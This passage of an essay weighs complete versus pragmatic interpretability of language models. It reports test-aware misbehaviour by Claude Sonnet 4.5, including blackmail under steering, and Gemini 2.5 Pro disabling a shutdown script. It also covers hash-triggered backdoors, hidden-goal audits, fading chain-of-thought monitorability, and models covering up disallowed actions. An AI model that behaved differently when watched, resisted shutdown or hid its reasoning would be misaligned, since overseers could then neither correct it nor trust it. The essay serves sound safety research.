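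For example, a table of all sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits in total. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" fits in a few hundred bits and needs no corrections. If a network got 100 of the sums wrong, a complete account would also have to list those errors, which take about 20 bits each. If the table contained random numbers, there would almost certainly be no rule to find. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one in 500 possible tables can be shortened by even ten bits.

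A language model learns both rules and facts, and many facts cannot be derived from any rule. Suppose a model has learned the birth years of a million people, spread evenly over a century. Each year takes about 6.6 bits, so a complete description of what the model has learned needs about 6.6 million bits for the birth years alone, roughly as much as the text of a long novel. A large model has learned far more than this, so a complete description of it is very unlikely to be short enough for a person to hold in mind.

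The model's mechanisms may still be simple. A telephone directory has no short complete description either, but people quickly learn to use one. If a model retrieves all the birth years in the same way, we can explain the mechanism once and leave the years in a table. The argument is more worrying if the model contains millions of separate mechanisms, each with its own exceptions. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model works in each way.

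The length of an explanation also depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues note that an explanation's complexity varies with a person's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. For example, the rule for modular addition is short only for someone who knows what a remainder is. New concepts could therefore make a network easier to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. This is their conjecture, roughly, that people can understand the explanations that networks contain. Finding a successful explanation would support the conjecture, but failing to find one would prove little, because no general method can find the shortest description of something or confirm that a given description is the shortest.

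A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised another possibility, that every small set of inputs has its own explanation but no single explanation covers all inputs. Similarly, we can assign angles to the points on any short arc of a circle without a jump, but on the full circle the angles have to jump somewhere, such as from 360 degrees back to 0. Nobody has shown that large networks are like this, but explaining a network's behavior on many separate prompts wouldn't rule it out.

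### Looking up only what a question needs

Perhaps nobody needs to hold the whole description in mind, because people could look up only the details relevant to their question about a model. Gao's commenter rejected this reply because ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network requires all the detail we hoped to avoid.

The objection is right that the whole network has to be checked, but a person doesn't always have to do it. If a network had a million neurons like those in the two-pixel network, a computer could confirm that the weights into each one add up to zero, and a person would need to understand only why this makes the network ignore overall brightness. Compact proofs also leave the checking to a computer and the understanding to a person. However, few interesting questions about a language model are known to have such a simple test, and the guarantees in compact proofs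 became much weaker when the proofs had to allow for many small errors.

ARC hopes to reduce the role of human understanding further. It wants algorithms that make estimates from a network's weights alone, including how often the network does something rare and unacceptable. Other tools would identify structure as training adds it to the weights and turn it into advice for these algorithms. An explanation of this kind could be far too long for a person to read. We might use it to estimate how often a model does something harmful without understanding how the model works.

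### When other parts compensate

An argument could be convincing without being certain. Gao's commenter once expected such arguments to make answers much more reliable than the pragmatic methods do, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and negative heads.

Self-repair occurs when other parts of a network make up for a part that someone has removed, as the backup name movers did in GPT-2 small. In a simple case, part *A* adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and part *B* supplies whatever is missing:

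score = *A* + *B*,  *B* = ReLU(10 − *A*)

Removing either part alone leaves the score at 10, so each appears useless, but removing both lowers it to 0. A negative head, which counteracts another head, also makes that head's contribution look smaller than it is. If *C* = −½*A* and the score is *A* + *C*, removing *A* lowers the score from 5 to 0, although *A* was adding 10.

Normalisation can cause some self-repair even if no part has learned to act as a backup. In the earlier example, it turned a stream of 3 and 4 into 0.6 and 0.8, and replacing the 3 with 0 raised the 0.8 to 1. If both numbers support the same answer, removing the part that wrote the 3 lowers the total from 1.4 to 1 rather than to 0.8.

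It is hard to argue that a part doesn't matter, because a model may compensate when the part is removed. Sutter and colleagues concede that their ablation in Llama is strong evidence but not proof, since the model may have compensated. Testing parts in combination helps, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of any size.

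Self-repair is a smaller problem for anyone who can read the weights. They can see from the formula for *B* that it responds to a shortfall in *A*, without removing anything. Self-repair is therefore a serious obstacle to explanations based on ablation, but it doesn't rule out a good explanation.

### How hard is it to find the right circuit?

A short explanation could exist and still take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied how the time needed to find various kinds of circuit grows with network size. Many of these problems, like counting linear regions, are intractable in the worst case for ordinary networks of stacked layers. Many remain intractable even when features such as the network's depth are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

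A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a network should answer "yes" to 14 prompts, and does so whenever at least one of five neurons is active:

| Neuron | Prompts on which it is active |
|---|---|
| A | 1–7 |
| B | 8–14 |
| C | 1–4 and 8–11 |
| D | 5, 6, 12 and 13 |
| E | 7 and 14 |

The smallest circuit that gets every prompt right is A and B. One shortcut is to keep adding the neuron that corrects the most remaining prompts. This adds C, then D, then E, giving a circuit of three neurons, none of which can be dropped. With five neurons we can try all 32 combinations, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Finding the smallest circuit is the set-cover problem, which has been known to be NP-hard since the 1970s.

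Adolfi and colleagues show that it is easy to find a circuit if we only require that it work on a given input and contain at least one neuron it can't do without. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if we remove neurons one at a time in any fixed order, removing some neuron must make the network fail. The circuit just before that removal meets both requirements. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests, even with a million neurons. But this circuit may be much larger than necessary.

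The hardness results, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits, concern the worst case. Training is also hard in the worst case. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with just three neurons is NP-complete, yet people routinely train networks with billions of weights. They don't need the best possible weights, and real data are seldom as awkward as the examples in the proof. Finding explanations may also be feasible in practice, since a circuit slightly larger than the smallest could still be useful.

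The comparison with training is encouraging, but the loss on new data directly measures how well training has worked, while an explanation can score well and still be wrong. Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases either, and ARC's 432-parameter network shows that even a very small one can be hard to explain.

Someone could also deliberately build a network that behaves normally unless the cryptographic hash of its input equals a particular value. Layers of ReLU neurons can compute such a hash, which is designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output to an input. We could understand every neuron in this network and explain the whole in one sentence, but still be unable to name an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

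## Is complete disentanglement worth pursuing?

No one has proved that a useful complete account of a trained network is possible or impossible, so researchers have to decide whether to keep working towards one or to work on something more likely to succeed. Experienced researchers disagree, although most want to make future AI systems safe. Many expect those systems to include artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

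### Debuggers and print statements

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's large sparse autoencoder and its weight-sparse transformers, compares studying a model only from the outside to finding a bug in a program with print statements. These show a few values each time the program runs, and the programmer guesses from them what went wrong. A debugger can stop the program at any line and show everything in its memory, and people who switch to one often discover that several of their guesses were wrong.

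The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour. A scheming model pretends to share its developers' aims until it can safely act against them, and it may answer every test question exactly as an honest model would. Asking more questions of the same kind won't tell us which model we have. But if the two models would act differently later, their computations must differ somewhere, so the answer is in the weights, although people may not be able to find it there.

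Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Unless people know why a safety method works, they can't say when it will stop working. Knowing why gives them a better chance of foreseeing which changes will break it. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

Although "full understanding" has no precise definition, Gao argues that people can measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and see how much worse the model performs, or they can apply causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of the best tests researchers can devise, so people use weaker versions and tighten them as the methods improve. But few people want to do the extra work of meeting a stricter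 test, because the resulting circuit looks no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test.

As evidence of progress, Gao notes that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, while about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the weight-sparse models. The comparison favours the weight-sparse models, as Gao partly admits, because OpenAI trained them to be readable. Gao's next milestone is a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Researchers could then learn from it how to build a readable GPT-2. Nobody has produced the GPT-1-level model yet, but Tigges and colleagues have since applied a test much like Gao's first measure to single neurons.

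### What partial understanding has achieved

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering too. It now asks each project to have a goal that matters for the safety of AGI and a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It thinks ambitious projects should meet the same standard.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against its developers' intentions) had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. A simple way to find one is to run the model on two contrasting prompts and take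 the difference:

*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real use),  *h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is an activation, and α sets the strength of the change. If the two prompts give activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *v* is (2, 0). With α = 1, an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4), which removes much of the signal that the model is being tested. With this kind of change, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

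The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. Lindsey's team also had only a very incomplete understanding of what the model was doing. These results support the pragmatic case, but the 8% blackmail rate is less reliable than it looks. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to any blackmail, one of the behaviours the researchers were testing for. The vector that did lead to blackmail might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that it did, but they say it is important to check. The experiment shows that the original 0% was unreliable, but the true rate is still uncertain.

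Another investigation did not need the model's internals at all. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.)

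A project supervised by the team shows how a proxy task can test understanding. The researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with its base model. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model went back to check its work. Once such a sentence had been started, the base model could finish it reasonably well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for the guess even though nobody traced a circuit.

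The team contrasts these results with what it sees as disappointing progress towards full reverse-engineering. Sparse dictionaries still leave large errors, and self-repair makes experiments that remove parts of a network hard to interpret. Modern models also work through long conversations in which they use tools and choose words partly at random, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure that drives the main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It thinks the field has succeeded mainly with the clear structure and made little progress on the rest.

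Even so, they call ambitious work one bet among several and do not want it to stop. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the posts appeared, Neel Nanda explained that the change concerns how his team tries to have an impact. The team's advice is for the next researcher who joins the field, and the team admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious work is overcrowded. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on that approach.

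### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's leaders once hoped to understand AI models completely. In 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the equivalent of an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He thought researchers might develop it before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had historically focused mainly on decomposing models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two applied priorities are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at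 several levels of abstraction.

One reason to pursue it is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as a safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If important steps take place only in the activations, people have to look for those steps in the activations.

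Another is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" or which part of its context led it to act. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's values, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

These questions are about particular models and events, so an answer can be useful long before anyone has a full account. But Google DeepMind's preference for simple methods seems to have a limit. Its researchers solved the Gemini puzzle by reading the chain of thought, which would have failed if the model's relevant reasoning had been only in its activations. The next simplest method would have involved examining the model's internals.

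### Starting from large-scale patterns

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they regard large models as complex systems, in which behaviour arises from many interacting parts. They think AI researchers should work from the top down, just as meteorologists predict storms without following molecules and psychologists study the mind without starting from single neurons. Researchers would look for patterns across many activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and use those patterns to monitor or control the model.

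Anthropic's steering vector fits the top-down approach well, since nobody needed to know which neurons or weights produced it. But like probes, top-down methods find only concepts that researchers thought to look for, whereas researchers using transcoder features found things they hadn't expected, such as planned rhymes. Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers, as happened with the false link between gender and verbs.

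In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that explanations of complex models are bound to be too complex to be useful. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to study than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are not discouraged by the complexity of living things. If current explanations fall short, Potts sees that as a reason to look for better ones.

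The comparison with biology is a better argument for continuing to study neural networks than for trying to disentangle them completely. Biologists have learned enough about cells to cure diseases, but they have no complete account of a single human cell. A system can also be deterministic and still be hard to follow, like the ten-fold tent map, which takes only 20 neurons.

Potts also rejects the view that AI is an engineering field that needs results more than theories. He compares this to telling structural engineers that they don't need models of wind. A related argument relies on the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts replies that understanding can also lead to simple methods that scale. For example, researchers studied how transformers keep track of word order,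 found limits in the original scheme, and replaced it with ones that work for much longer texts.

### Would anyone have funded Newton?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that its way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before developing their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years, they might have worked on something else. On this view, the great breakthroughs come from curiosity, and their uses are nearly impossible to predict.

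Some of Potts's examples support the objection. Interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated phrase such as "Aunt Sally". Their finding later helped other people design better state-space models, a competing type of language model. The steering vector in the Sonnet audit likewise relies on the idea that directions stand for concepts, and nobody developed that idea to audit Claude.

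Google DeepMind's researchers accept that undirected work may produce the largest discoveries, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be. They still expect the field to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They propose limiting exploration to about two weeks, then asking whether the findings can be used to predict or change anything. A researcher may continue after that, but only by deciding to. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from modest steps, and that AI risk can fall substantially without a breakthrough.

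Lindsey's team takes a middle course, following its curiosity and using tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before noticing that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent it. They asked only afterwards whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that starting from a task would have led to this finding, but they attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

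It's hard to settle this by counting successes, because people remember Newton and forget the curious researchers who found nothing. It would be fairer to take the interpretability findings that people rely on today and count how many began with a practical goal. Even that count would be weak evidence about breakthroughs that take decades.

### Useful tools, or just plausible ones?

The opposite worry is that pragmatic research will produce neither understanding nor safety. A researcher might find a direction that improves a score without knowing what it represents or having any reason to expect it to work on the next model. Google DeepMind's researchers recognise this danger. A lie detector that responds only to admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test set and still miss lies that come without such an admission.

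*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the field's problems with a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scan contained so many measurements that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can similarly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

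Researchers who pursue complete disentanglement face this problem too, since a false circuit can look as convincing as a false direction. Google DeepMind's researchers say they no longer believe that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous. They think rigour comes from trying to disprove hypotheses and combining different kinds of evidence.

Potts defends interpretability research, but he conceded that he had hoped to offer a case where it helped fix a prominent safety problem and had none. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it with better training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did not use circuits or activations to do any of this. If his own reputation depended on assessing a model's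 risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit came soon afterwards and is the kind of case Potts was missing, although it used a simple tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another case. The method uses two copies of a language model, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilding accurate. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. Pragmatic tools have therefore helped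 to correct safety tests, but nobody has shown that they can replace such tests.

### Can a partial account support an assurance?

Suppose a company wants to assure the public that its new model is not secretly working against it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes an earlier post in which Nanda was optimistic that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to find misalignment "tells us little".

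How much passing an audit lowers the risk that a model is misaligned depends on the share of misaligned models the audit catches. If 100 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and an audit catches 30% of those and never flags a sound one, then 70 misaligned models and all 900 sound ones pass. The risk that a model is misaligned is 10% before the audit and still 7.2% after it passes. If the audit caught 95%, only five misaligned models would pass, and the risk would fall to about 0.6%. A partial method can therefore support a strong assurance, provided that it misses very few misaligned models and we know this.

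Researchers estimate the catch rate by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In a study by Marks and colleagues, teams tried to work out a model's hidden goal. Google DeepMind's researchers value the study but point out that the teams had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the task was a clever search through text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly remove this weakness. In their tests, AI agents given written descriptions of activations investigated misaligned models better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the training data. But people had planted the misalignment, and a goal that arises by accident, or that a capable model tries to hide, could be harder to find.

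A complete account would expose any hidden mechanism. For the network triggered by a secret hash value, it would at least reveal that a trigger exists, which is what an auditor most needs to know. An account of 99% of the network might miss this. Much of the benefit of completeness may therefore come only at the end if the goal is assurance, whereas the first few per cent can be enough to repair a known fault. The two camps disagree partly because they often have different uses in mind.

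Nanda does not expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks the work is worth doing just to make the systems that come before superintelligence safer. On that view, any assurance of safety has to combine imperfect evidence from several methods.

A harder version of the hidden-goal test would help settle the matter. One group would hide behaviours in some models, using techniques the auditors do not know, and leave other models unaltered. Some auditors would then examine all the models with partial tools, and others would examine them with the most complete accounts available. If partial tools kept catching nearly all the hidden behaviours as the hiding improved, the case for completeness would be much weaker.

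### Will the findings carry over?

Gao and Google DeepMind's team both want their work to apply to future models. Gao hopes that circuit motifs will carry over, while the team expects methods to carry over better than facts. The team argues that when a model is far from the systems that matter, most of what people learn about it has no direct use, but studying it can show which techniques work. The team holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not generalise.

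There is some evidence for each view. The Clock and Pizza networks show that an explanation of one network may not carry over to another. Yet researchers have found fairly readable neurons in several families of language models. With steering vectors, it is mainly the method that carries over, since people have to calculate a new vector for each model. A full circuit diagram would be at least as specific to one set of weights, so Gao's argument depends on whether the motifs recur.

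Outsiders also can't check whether Goodfire's neuron techniques work on the most important models, which are closed and have unpublished designs. testingthewaters regrets this but expects at least some of the techniques to work, perhaps until fully recurrent models, which feed their internal state back into themselves at every step, become standard.

If AGI turned out to be nothing like a language model, Google DeepMind's researchers would be less enthusiastic about their own approach, but also about nearly all experimental safety research. They expect that the first truly dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, will resemble current ones. For people who disagree, they recommend topics that have stayed relevant across many designs, such as superposition. Less than a year later, Cammarata disputed how much superposition explains, so it is hard to predict which topics will last.

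Researchers could test this by publishing predictions about a model before it exists. They would state which structures they expect to find and which methods should work without adjustment, then count how many predictions held. If findings held across several changes in model design, that would be a much stronger reason to expect them in AGI than any argument from principle.

### How much time is there?

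A method that takes 15 years to develop is of no use if the systems it is meant for arrive in five. Google DeepMind's researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. Gao gives no date for full understanding and accepts that it may be impossible, but thinks it would be valuable enough to justify the attempt.

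Beliefs about when AGI will arrive do not explain the whole disagreement. Google DeepMind's researchers say they would want frequent tests against reality even if AGI were 20 years away, because long projects usually succeed through intermediate steps. Gao also wants such feedback, but would measure the steps by how faithful an explanation is instead of by what someone can do with it. People can improve on either measure without making progress. Google DeepMind's team learned little from lower reconstruction error about whether its sparse autoencoders were useful, and a shortcut can score well on a practical task.

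The developments that Lindsey describes make the choice more urgent but don't clearly favour either side. If models stop writing down their reasoning, people will soon need ways to examine activations, which favours tools that are nearly ready. But the easy methods that made partial understanding look productive will also become less reliable.

People can agree on signs that would change their minds about pursuing complete disentanglement, even though no experiment can show when AGI will arrive. If researchers produced a readable GPT-1 within a year or two and a readable GPT-2 soon after, a complete account of a large model would seem possible before AGI arrives. If they still hadn't produced a readable GPT-1 after several more years, most people who expect AGI soon would have good reason to stop waiting for a complete account.

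### When AI agents do the work

These estimates of time and cost mostly assume that people do the research, but AI agents already do some of it. They wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to choose neurons for safety tasks. Cammarata wants to study networks directly with experiments "at agentic scale", which is one reason he thinks the outlook is better than he had feared. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

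By a rough estimate, agents could cut the time needed to describe every neuron in a model from years to weeks. The largest Gemma model that inneratom-ai studied has about 1.3 million neurons. If a person needed an hour to describe each one, the job would take about 670 working years. Shallow Review's 100 to 200 researchers would need three to seven years, by which time the model would be long out of date. A thousand agents working at the same speed without a break would need about eight weeks.

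Examining the interactions between neurons would take much longer. The same model has nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons, so the thousand agents would need about 28 years if they spent one second on each pair, and they would still have ignored larger groups. Most pairs presumably don't matter, but somebody has to work out which ones do. Agents make the labelling practical, but they can make a complete account practical only if networks have enough structure for them to skip nearly all the combinations.

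Agents can also produce mistakes faster than people can check them. A simple safeguard, based on the dead salmon example, is to mix networks with random weights in with the trained ones, without telling the agents which are which, and count how many meaningful mechanisms they report in the random ones. If they explain the random networks as confidently as the trained ones, we have little reason to trust their explanations.

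For a more direct answer, agents could try to explain an entire small language model. Researchers would then replace all its activations with values predicted from the agents' explanation and measure how much of the model's ability remained. Repeating this with larger models would show how quickly the cost grows. If the cost rose roughly in line with the number of neurons, completely explaining a large model would depend mainly on budget. If it rose much faster, adding agents would soon stop being enough.

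### An account that only machines can hold

Suppose the agents succeed, and their account of a model passes every test but fills a million pages, more than a person could read in a lifetime. Gao's commenter considered one reading of ambitious interpretability under which a person must be able to answer any question about the model without just handing it to another system. By that standard, the account would not give anyone full understanding.

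The standard is stricter than the one people usually apply to complicated things. No engineer knows every detail of an airliner, but we still say people understand airliners, because for each part somebody can explain what it does and others can check the explanation. An account held by AI systems could come close to this if a person could ask about any part, follow the answer and test it with an experiment, though the understanding would be spread over many conversations.

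The AI systems might instead be able to give only verdicts, such as "this model will not help with an attack". If those verdicts had always been right, people might have excellent reasons to trust them. They would then know something important about the model without understanding it, just as someone can trust a calculator's square roots without knowing how it finds them. ARC's proposed algorithms may offer this kind of reliability, which could be enough for many safety decisions.

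The problem remains even when the answers are readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate descriptions in ordinary English, but their training method does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable. They found the descriptions informative but still checked the important ones by other means.

This checking matters even more when the systems that explain a model are similar to it and may share its faults. If a person can follow an explanation well enough to design an experiment that would expose a mistake in it, they understand at least that part of the network. If only another AI system could find the mistake, people would have to decide how far to trust that system too.
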